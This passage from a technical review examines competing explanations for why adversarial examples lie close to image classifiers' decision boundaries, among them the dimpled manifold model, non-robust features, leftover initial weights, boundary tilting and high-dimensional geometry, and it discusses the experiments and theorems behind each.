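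Their theoretical model shows how this could work without any dimples. The two classes are Gaussian clouds with opposite means and the same covariance, and the boundary between them is always flat. As an example, take two independent input values. The first is a strong pattern with mean ±1 and standard deviation 0.5. The second is a faint but more reliable pattern with mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.02. In the formula of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training replaces each variance s by

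s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ tends to be smaller for stronger attackers. Setting λ to 10 gives these results:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from class mean to boundary | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy | almost 100% | 98% |
| Cosine between gradient and line joining the class means | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| Distance if only the strong pattern may change | 7.2 | 1.0 |

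The boundary has turned by 67 degrees without bending. It is eight times as far away, accuracy has fallen slightly, and the perturbation now points almost directly at the other class. So a larger distance, lower accuracy and recognisable perturbations are not specific evidence for deeper dimples.

The two explanations differ in the last row. In the Gaussian example, adversarial training makes it much easier to attack by changing the strong pattern alone, because the faint pattern no longer outweighs it. Shamir and colleagues expect the on-manifold distance to stay about the same. Results from Xiao and colleagues slightly favour Shamir's view, since adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made their on-manifold attack, which changes a generative model's code, a little harder instead of easier. But that attack doesn't limit the distance in image space, so the evidence is weak.

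Shamir and colleagues similarly say that adversarial training makes the network learn something essentially different under the features account, but a similar boundary with deeper dimples under their own. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves the features version for a two-layer convolutional network on structured data, where ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust feature and adversarial training strengthens the robust feature and suppresses the non-robust one. The proof assumes that the data contain both kinds of feature, so it doesn't show how well this description fits photographs.

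An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is harder for the dimple account to explain. For each training image, they changed an unrelated image until both produced the same response in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. They then gave the changed image the training image's label. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the changed images was fairly robust on the normal test set. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

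The robust version of the training set contained no adversarial examples, so no one had deliberately thickened the sheet. Its construction might have thickened the sheet by accident, by scattering the images off the original manifold, and one could check this by measuring their distance from it. If that did not happen, the dimpled manifold model does not explain why ordinary training would produce deep dimples on one set of images and shallow ones on another.

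### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from:

1. Train a first network on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, and add a small perturbation that makes the first network give the image that class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, the images look unchanged and the labels look wrong.
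4. Train a second network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

They chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to one particular other class. The second network's accuracy on the ordinary test images was:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
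| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The fixed-rule result is more informative, even though its accuracy is lower, because a network that learned from the visible content under that rule would label every dog with the same wrong class and score close to zero.

With random targets, a network could also learn from small changes to robust features. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Assigning new labels at random makes the feature uncorrelated with them, but an attack that shifts it by 0.1 towards each target creates a small correlation. With the fixed rule, the feature still points strongly to the original class, and a shift of 0.1 is too small to reverse this.

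Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbation changes non-robust features to match the target class. A cat image relabelled "guacamole" therefore has the non-robust features of guacamole, and the second network learns these features, which also help it recognise real guacamole. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether such features are useful in general, since the ones in these data sets come from supervised classifiers.

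### The same result from shifted sheets

Shamir and colleagues explain the result without appealing to features. In their explanation, natural images lie on a film at height zero, with "cat" above it and "guacamole" below.

1. The first network's film passes at height −ε under the cats and +ε over the guacamoles.
2. The attack moves the cats down to −2ε and the guacamoles up to +2ε. The shifted cats now have the label "guacamole" and the shifted guacamoles the label "cat".
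3. The second network's film clings to this warped sheet, so it is near −2ε where the cats were and near +2ε where the guacamoles were.
4. Dimpling moves the film a distance ε to the correct side of each new label. It rises to −ε above the shifted cats and sinks to +ε below the shifted guacamoles.

The second film is now where the first one was, so the second network classifies natural images correctly.

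The third step is doubtful. All images labelled "cat" are now at +2ε and those labelled "guacamole" at −2ε, so a flat film at height zero already separates them, with twice the clearance and no dimples. That film would pass through the natural images, and the second network would label them no better than chance. The pushes in Shamir's account of training would then make matters worse, because a shifted cat labelled "guacamole" pushes the film up, when the film has to go down to put the natural cat on the correct side. The second network would learn to match the visible content to the wrong labels and score below chance.

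Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, got this below-chance result on CIFAR-10 with an attack that pushes an image towards the target class for one network while keeping it in the correct class for ten others. Nakkiran intended the attack to remove the on-manifold part of the perturbation, which contains features of the target class, and keep the off-manifold part. Both this attack and PGD fooled the original network at least 98.6% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment.

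| Attack | Also fools a newly trained network | Second network's accuracy, true labels | Agreement with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, maximum norm | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, maximum norm | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, Euclidean | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations move images across the first network's boundary, as PGD's do, but the second network learns almost nothing useful from them. If crossing the boundary off the manifold were enough for the second network to learn, as in Shamir's four steps, it should have learned at least as much from these perturbations as from PGD's. However, Nakkiran didn't measure their angle to the manifold, so they may not be more perpendicular to it than PGD's.

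The table also links learning from the mislabelled images to the transfer of attacks between networks. Ilyas and colleagues had found that architectures that learned more from these images were also easier to fool with attacks made for the first network. Engstrom and colleagues report that Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend. Shared non-robust features would explain both the learning and the transfer, but Shamir and colleagues leave transfer as an open problem.

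Another of Nakkiran's experiments fits the dimpled manifold model better. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was also robust after one epoch, but once it had fitted nearly all 10,000 training images, changes of 0.01 per pixel altered its prediction for almost every test image. The wrong labels mix the classes within the black and white groups, and Shamir and colleagues expect the decision boundary to cling to the images when classes are mixed like this. However, the noise fills all the dimensions, so the boundary came close to the images even though they don't lie on a thin sheet.

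### What a perturbation contains

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out why the mislabelled training succeeds in a simple case. They studied networks with one hidden layer whose training images are nearly perpendicular to each other. After long training, such a network has a flat boundary, where

λ₁y₁(x₁ · z) + … + λ_N y_N(x_N · z) = 0.

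Here z is the input, x₁ to x_N are the training images, y₁ to y_N are their labels (±1), and the λ's are positive weights. The shortest perturbation is perpendicular to this boundary, so it is a weighted sum of all the training images, each with the sign of its label.

The second network's boundary then has two terms. One comes from the visible images with their wrong labels, and the other is the first network's boundary function multiplied by the length of the perturbation. With random labels, the first term largely cancels. For a test image weakly correlated with all N training images in n dimensions, the first term is at most of order n/N, compared with n/√N for the second. The second network therefore agrees with the first. The proof requires perturbations about √N times smaller than those used in practice, or about 224 times smaller for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

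Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to pure noise, so that the second network never saw a natural image. It still classified 28% to 33% of MNIST digits correctly, depending on the type of attack. Shamir's explanation can't account for this, because the noise contains no sheet of digits for the boundary to follow. On CIFAR-10, which consists of photographs, the accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing.

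Their later paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), drops the assumption about perpendicular images. It proves that in a sufficiently wide two-layer network, a single-step perturbation has the direction of

a weighted sum of the training images, signed by their labels + a remainder.

Images similar to the attacked one count more in the sum. The sum grows with training time and the number of input values, while the remainder, which comes largely from the random starting weights, stays about the same size. The theory applies only to networks whose weights barely change during training, and it does not account for the more abstract features that deep networks learn.

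If this also holds for deeper networks, it would explain Nakkiran's table. Networks trained on the same data share the weighted sum, so it transfers and a new network can learn from it. An attack that avoids what other networks respond to would have to rely on the remainder, which differs from network to network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) similarly distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. The weighted sum would also make the perturbations of different images similar. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes such shared directions and takes them as a sign that classifiers exploit simple, brittle features.

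Shamir and colleagues regard their model and the features account as complementary, and associate off-manifold directions with non-robust features. That association can't hold if the manifold is a flat sheet. Every natural image then has zero height above the sheet, so height can't predict the label, which a non-robust feature must do by definition. A weighted sum of images on a flat sheet through the origin also stays on that sheet, which fits Shamir's finding that perturbations were almost entirely on-manifold for linearly generated images.

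The two accounts can be compatible if the manifold is curved. A direction that is perpendicular to the manifold at one cat image may run along it elsewhere, where it can separate cats from guacamoles. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 also vary more than enough to span all 3,072 input dimensions, so a weighted sum of them can be nearly perpendicular to the manifold at a given image and still contain information about the classes. One could test this by repeating the mislabelled training with Shamir's off-manifold attack, using the same perturbation length as for ordinary PGD. If the second network still learned to classify natural images, directions perpendicular to the manifold at each image would have to contain useful features.

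## How a nearly flat boundary can lie close

A completely flat boundary can pass very close to natural images. A typical CIFAR-10 photograph is about 14 units from the dataset's average image. If a random plane passes through that average, only about 1/55 of this distance is perpendicular to the plane, so the plane lies about 0.25 from the photograph. That is similar to the distances measured on ordinary trained networks. A random plane is useless as a classifier, and a good classifier's boundary could be much farther away. CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 2.83 apart, so a boundary could separate them and stay 1.4 away from each one. A theory of adversarial examples therefore needs to explain why training leaves the boundary about as close as a random plane would be.

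### Weights that training never corrects

Melamed and colleagues prove that training can leave steep slopes exactly as it found them. They study networks with one hidden layer of m ReLUs,

N(x) = u₁·relu(w₁ · x) + … + u_m·relu(w_m · x),

where the sign of N is the predicted class. The outer weights u are fixed at ±1/√m. Training adjusts only the w's, which start as random vectors with variance 1/n per entry. All the training images lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace. The argument then takes three steps:

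1. Each training step changes w_i by a combination of training images, so the part of w_i perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value.
2. At an image in the subspace, the perpendicular part of the gradient of N is the sum of u_i times this leftover part, over the hidden units that are active there.
3. Each leftover part has n − k random entries with variance 1/n, and each u_i² is 1/m. If a fraction a of the units is active, the sum has a length of about √(a(n − k)/n).

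The theorem guarantees a length of at least √(a(n − k)/2n), except with probability e^(−(n−k)/16). If half the units are active and the images occupy 98 of 3,072 dimensions, the typical perpendicular slope is 0.70 and the theorem's lower bound is 0.49.

A steep slope at the image doesn't prove that the boundary is near, because ReLUs switch on and off as the input moves away from it. A second theorem therefore constructs a perturbation that changes the label. This perturbation adds up the leftover parts of the hidden units that favour the other class and subtracts those of the units that favour the current one. Its length is proportional to N, and its direction is the same for all images of one class. The proof requires n − k to be at least 32(m − 1)ln(m²n), which allows no more than eight hidden units at CIFAR-10's size. Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of their proof technique.

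This mechanism produces off-manifold adversarial examples without cones. It implies that one perturbation should fool the network on many images, but it can't explain why attacks transfer between networks with different starting weights.

Leftover weights don't explain how short the distances are either. In the theorem's scaling, a CIFAR-10 image is about 55 long. Training has nearly stopped when the margin reaches 4.6, and with a slope of 0.70 that puts the boundary about 6.6 away, or 12% of the image's length. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the distance is less than 1% of the image's length. Training must therefore make deep networks steeper than their starting weights alone would.

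The theory suggests two remedies. Smaller starting weights reduce the perpendicular slope in proportion. A penalty on large weights multiplies the leftover part by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, about 87,000 steps would shrink it by a factor of 78, enough to make the boundary's distance from the image comparable to the image's length.

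Melamed and colleagues tested the first remedy on a three-layer network and MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights in the first layer increased the distance to the boundary for unrestricted attacks and for attacks perpendicular to the data, but hardly changed it for attacks within the 32 dimensions, as expected if leftover slopes had kept the boundary close. Deleting the perpendicular part of the first-layer weights after training would be a more direct test. This leaves every score on the subspace unchanged, so any increase in distance would come from removing the leftover slopes and not from the boundary taking a simpler route through the data.

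### Directions that training corrects slowly

The theorem assumes that the data lie exactly in a flat subspace, and Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. Photographs don't meet this condition. The CIFAR-10 training images, for example, vary at least slightly in all 3,072 dimensions.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) further object, in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, that with enough training the weights along the subspace keep growing while the leftover parts stay fixed, so they eventually stop mattering. They accept that the leftover parts can matter in practice, because training always stops before that point, but they don't think these parts are the main cause of adversarial examples.

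In Haldar and colleagues' own model, the images form clusters. Each cluster has a single label and lies on a flat sheet shifted by a random offset in all n directions. The weights of a fully trained two-layer network are weighted sums of the training images, so they contain these offsets. On natural inputs the offsets only add a constant to what each hidden unit receives, but an attacker can change that constant by moving the input off the sheet. Haldar and colleagues prove that the change to the input needed for an attack shrinks as the gap between the number of input values and the dimension of the sheets grows, and that it tends to zero in the maximum norm.

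As in the previous model, the adversarial directions lead off the manifold. But here they come from the data, because the offsets differ between clusters and each cluster has a label. Two networks trained on the same images would share these directions, so an attack made for one could also work on the other.

Spare dimensions don't seem to be the only problem, because compressing images to their main directions of variation doesn't make networks robust. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, try to explain this by treating "off-manifold" as a matter of degree. The data vary a lot in on-manifold directions and little in off-manifold ones.

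Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of the animals, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. Beaks distinguish the remaining cases, so a good classifier must also use this low-variance feature. Gradient descent learns it slowly because the high-variance direction limits the step size to roughly the inverse of its variance, and progress per step in any other direction is proportional to that direction's variance. A feature with a tenth of the standard deviation therefore takes about 100 times as many steps.

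The proofs cover logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, whose boundaries are exactly flat, so only the angle can be wrong. Suppose the birds are at height 1 and the insects at height −1, and their wing lengths overlap from −3 to 3 on some scale. The best boundary is the horizontal line at height zero, which is 1 unit from every animal. A line through the origin that falls by 1 for every 3 units of wing length also classifies everything correctly, but it touches the bird with the shortest wings.

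For a bird in the middle of the overlap, the tilted line is still 0.95 away. In this example, slow learning explains why some inputs are closer to the boundary than they need to be, but not why nearly all of them are close. Nearly all of them would be close only if the two classes were already close together in the low-variance direction.

Haldar and colleagues found that much longer training, or an optimization method that corrects for the unequal variances, made networks considerably more robust. Batch normalization, a common way of rescaling a network's internal values, reduced the benefit. In one small example, accuracy reached 100% within 100 epochs and the boundary kept improving long afterwards. If this were the main effect in image classifiers, the average boundary distance should grow late in training. In the published curves for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the distance slowly declines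 instead, although those runs may have been too short.

### Tilted planes

In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed adversarial examples to networks being locally linear. The random plane through the average CIFAR-10 image shows why linearity could be enough. An attacker can cross it by changing each colour value by about 1.4 brightness levels out of 255, raising or lowering each one to move the image toward the plane. Each change has little effect, but the effects of thousands of them add up. At ImageNet size, where there are more values to change, a fifth of a level is enough if the images vary as much per value.

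In 2016, Tanay and Griffin proposed boundary tilting as another reason for the boundary's position. A flat boundary can correctly separate two classes on a sheet and still tilt so far that it almost lies along the sheet. If the boundary meets the sheet at an angle θ, and an image is a distance D from the boundary along the sheet, the image's shortest distance to the boundary is D sin θ. Attacks on Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network needed perturbations of 0.30 without restrictions and 1.87 along the estimated manifold. A single flat boundary with those distances would meet the manifold at about 9 degrees.

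The tilted plane and the dimpled manifold model both predict that adversarial perturbations point off the manifold, but they differ in how the distance to the boundary varies between images. With a tilted plane, an image twice as far from the border along the manifold is also twice as far from the boundary, whereas dimples keep the boundary at a similar distance from images near the border and far from it. Plotting the two distances against each other for a few hundred images would show which description is better. A single plane can't fully describe the boundary for CIFAR-10, whose classes are too mixed together for a linear classifier to separate well. A real network would need many tilted pieces, and the boundary would bend somewhat where they join.

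### Random networks are nearly linear close to an image

Daniely and Schacham's theorem covers untrained, fully connected networks whose layers shrink quickly, and later work removed the restriction on width. Most image classifiers, however, are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. An earlier proof for convolutional networks showed only that an adversarial example exists within a longer distance, and it gave no method for finding the perturbation.

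Daniely and Mehalel (2026) closed this gap in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. They prove that, with probability at least 0.95, one gradient step of constant length changes the label that a random convolutional network gives an input. If most of the input's values are not close to zero, this length is of order ‖x‖/√n. No general result could give a smaller order, because a random linear classifier needs a change of this size.

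The proof combines three facts about the network's output H near an input x:

1. The output is small, at most a constant A.
2. The gradient at x has a length of at least a constant C.
3. Within a distance 2A/C of x, the gradient never differs from its value at x by more than C/3.

The gradient therefore has length at least 2C/3 throughout this ball. Following it downhill for a distance of 2A/C lowers the output by at least 4A/3, which is more than enough to change its sign.

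The third fact also limits the boundary's shape. A gradient of length at least C that changes by at most C/3 can turn by no more than 19.5 degrees. Since the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, every piece of boundary inside the ball faces within 19.5 degrees of the same direction. The limit tightens as the number of positions in the image grows, so the nearby boundary is flatter on larger images. A sharp spike therefore can't explain why the boundary lies so close in these networks, but a gentle cone could still exist, because the paraboloid that kept random noise from returning to the wrong class turned by only about 1 degree over a distance of 0.3.

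The theorem requires a smooth activation function, which rules out the ReLU but not its smooth variants. It also requires the number of layers to stay constant and the widths not to increase much. It doesn't favour off-manifold directions, since an untrained network has seen no data. Most importantly, it doesn't cover trained networks, and not all of those are this close to linear. On ViT-B/16, longer attacks succeeded much more often because they changed direction as they went. One could check how far the result holds during training by measuring how much the gradient turns between an image and its nearest boundary point at several stages. If it turns less than about 20 degrees throughout and the boundary remains close, sharp bending doesn't explain why the boundary is close.

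### Noise as a test of flatness

A flat boundary makes an exact prediction about random noise. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that if a flat boundary is at distance d and the noise is spread evenly over a ball of radius r, the noise crosses the boundary with a probability of at most

½(1 − d²/r²)^(n/2).

A flat boundary can lie close to nearly all the data and still be accurate and stable under noise. Take two classes that each fill a ball of radius 1, with centres 0.2 apart and a flat boundary halfway between them. The balls would overlap almost entirely in a drawing, but in 3,072 dimensions, with the points spread evenly, the boundary misclassifies at most one point in ten million. Nearly all points are between 0.05 and 0.15 from the boundary, while two random points of the same class are about 1.4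 apart. The data fill every dimension, so they don't lie on a lower-dimensional manifold, and the wrong-class region is half the space, not a cone. A perturbation that pushes one point well across the boundary also moves most others of its class across it.

The slope of a curved boundary limits how close it can come to an image. If the boundary is at height h above the image, measured along a fixed direction, and its greatest slope is L, then its nearest point is at least h/√(1 + L²) away. With slopes of up to 45 degrees, the nearest point is at most 29% closer than the point directly above the image. For a boundary at a height of 3 to come within 0.3, it would have to be as steep as 84 degrees somewhere.

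Sutton and colleagues tested random noise on networks that each separated two classes. For every image on which their attack had succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations, up to 5 or 10 times as long as the adversarial one, and counted the images for which at least one changed the label. The last column gives the share expected if the boundary were flat and the attack had found its nearest point.

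| Test images | Noise length ÷ adversarial length | Images misclassified under noise | Flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 2.57% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 40.57% | 0.003% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 13.35% | 0.002% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 57.43% | 99% |

In three of the four rows, noise was far more harmful than predicted for a flat boundary. The boundary may curve around the image, but a simpler explanation is that the attack didn't find the nearest boundary point. On CIFAR-10, a flat boundary would give the observed 41% if the adversarial perturbations were typically 1.6 times as long as necessary.

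The last row is harder to reconcile with a flat boundary, which would let noise change the label of almost every image. In the experiment, 43% of the images kept their labels. If the attack overestimated the distance to the boundary, a flat boundary would let noise change even more labels. For many of these images, the boundary must therefore curve away from the image on the sides, as it does around a bulge. The bulge need not be sharp, but flatness is only an approximation for these networks. Sutton and colleagues also trained networks on noisy images, which greatly reduced accuracy and did little to stop adversarial attacks.

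### Small errors on a sphere

Adversarial examples can lie on the data manifold. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. One ReLU network made no errors on 20 million random points. A search restricted to the inner sphere still found misclassified points that were, on average, 0.18 away from random points on that sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart.

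Their theorem explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. If a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ. With 1% errors in 500 dimensions this is 0.10, and with one error in ten million it is 0.23. The error region that keeps the greatest average distance from the other points is a cap, the part of the sphere that a flat plane cuts off. Any other shape of the same size comes closer on average, so a flat cut is the best case and already leaves the errors close by.

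A second network in the same study could only form an ellipsoidal boundary, which is smooth. After training on a million points, its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion, but the ellipsoid was on the wrong side of one of the two spheres along most of its 500 axes. With an unlimited supply of training points, the same network learned a perfect boundary. So the errors come from too little data, and high dimension only makes them lie close to correctly classified points.

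The theorem is much weaker for photographs. If the images of a class were spread over a 20-dimensional sphere with a radius of 14, and the network misclassified 5% of them, the average on-manifold distance to an error could be as large as 5. That is at least twenty times the distances that attacks achieve on ordinary networks. The effect requires data that fill hundreds of dimensions, and natural images probably don't.

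### Room off the manifold

If natural images occupy few dimensions, the codimension of the image manifold may matter more than the number of input values. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that high codimension is a key source of adversarial examples. To withstand every change of length ε, a classifier must be right throughout the tube of radius ε around the manifold. This tube has the full dimension of the input space, and the training images provide little information about most of it.

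They make this precise by comparing the tube with balls of the same radius around the training images. Suppose the images form a regular grid on a flat 20-dimensional sheet in 3,072 dimensions, dense enough for the balls to cover the sheet. By their formula, the balls then contain at most about 10⁻²⁰ of the tube's volume. They model adversarial training as producing a classifier that is only guaranteed to be right inside the balls, so it could be wrong almost everywhere else in the tube.

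Real networks do better than this worst case. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the CIFAR-10 test images too, although those images were not at the centres of any balls. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also show that high codimension alone does not make a classifier vulnerable. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image, has the same spare directions. They prove that it is robust when the training images are dense enough, because moving straight off the manifold increases the distances to all the nearby images similarly. However, it has little practical use on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy is 35%.

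Codimension therefore gives the attacker many off-manifold directions, but it doesn't determine where the boundary is or whether it bends. One could test this by adding constant border pixels to the training images, which raises the codimension without changing the distances between images. If the boundary came closer without bending more, that would support an explanation based on the extra off-manifold directions. According to Melamed and colleagues' argument, the effect should then be smaller in a network with smaller initial weights.

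### The same images at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, changed the number of input values while keeping the pictures' content the same. They shrank three image collections to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels and trained 192 networks, each on one size.

A well-known theorem by Shafahi and colleagues shows that adversarial examples are inevitable if the images of a class are spread widely enough over the cube of possible images. Natural images are not spread widely enough, because the volume that a class occupies shrinks at least exponentially with the number of values per image. For pictures of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the measured volumes mean that the theorem guarantees nothing for perturbations shorter than about 28, which is more than the distance between two random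 points in the cube (about 23).

In the experiments, adversarial examples did get easier to make as the images grew. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measure a perturbation by its mean squared change per value, and the level at which 90% of attacks succeed fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 between the smallest and largest images. The Euclidean length is the square root of this measure times n, and it can tell a different story. These are the figures for ResNet-50 on photographs of food:

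| Image width | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared change, ordinary training | 0.0000135 | 0.0000049 | 0.0000021 | 0.0000017 |
| Euclidean length, ordinary training | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Euclidean length, adversarial training | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 |

As images get larger, the Euclidean distance to the boundary grows, but the distances between images grow faster. Enlarging an image repeats roughly the same content over more pixels, so the distances between images grow by a factor of about 6 from the first column to the last. Relative to those distances, the ordinary network's boundary is 2.8 times closer at the largest size than at the smallest. If the boundary behaved like a random plane, its Euclidean distance would stay constant, so its relative distance would shrink by the full factor of 6. The ordinary network falls between that case and one where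 the distance to the boundary grows in proportion to the distances between images.

The task matters as well. In another collection, the networks had to identify which of ten image generators had made a picture. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the Euclidean length fell from 0.29 to 0.16. The clues may be in fine detail that shrinking removes, so larger images would give the network faint patterns to rely on.

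None of this shows whether the boundary bends or whether the attacks leave the manifold, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open. Part of the question could be tested on the same networks by comparing how the first-order distance and the measured distance change with image size. If they changed in proportion, steeper slopes would explain the trend. If the measured distance shrank faster, the linear approximation would be getting worse, and bending might be part of the reason.

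### Class regions with thousands of dimensions

Salvatore and colleagues study the region that the attacker is trying to reach, rather than the boundary. For each class, they take the set of all inputs that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They measure the set's effective dimension with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the set's principal directions. The ratio is n if the set varies equally in all n directions and 1 if it varies in only one.

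For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the result was about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. For CLIP it was more than 135,000 of 150,528, even when the text description was gibberish. Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples are close because such regions fill nearly the whole space. As they predicted, across 18 CIFAR-10 networks the more robust ones had regions of lower dimension, though even the most robust network's regions had about 250 dimensions.

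One simplified model treats each class region as an ellipsoid at a random position. Each dimension the ellipsoid does not extend into adds about 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random point. As the ellipsoid goes from a few dimensions to all 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 to 50. The remaining distance, about 7, is still many times larger than the 0.1 to 0.25 that attacks need, so the model explains why the distance shrinks as dimensions are added but not why it is as small as it is in practice.

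A region's high dimension doesn't determine how close it lies to the images. A half-space behind a flat boundary has the full dimension of the input space whether the boundary is 0.1 or 10 away from the images. In the earlier example with two Gaussian clouds, adversarial training moved a flat boundary eight times further away, and each class still occupied a half-space.

The sampling method could also produce part of the correlation. To draw an example from a region, Salvatore and colleagues start from uniform noise and change it until the network is confident of the class. If the network needs only a small change, the result is still almost uniform noise, which already has a participation ratio close to n. A robust network needs a larger change, which leaves more structure in the image and lowers the ratio. Dimension and distance would then both reflect the size of the change the network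 needs. Sampling each region with a long random walk would remove this link, because the samples would no longer depend on the starting noise.

The proposal makes no prediction about cones. A narrow spike that pointed at a photograph and opened into a large region would have the same participation ratio as a half-space, because almost none of the samples would come from the tip.
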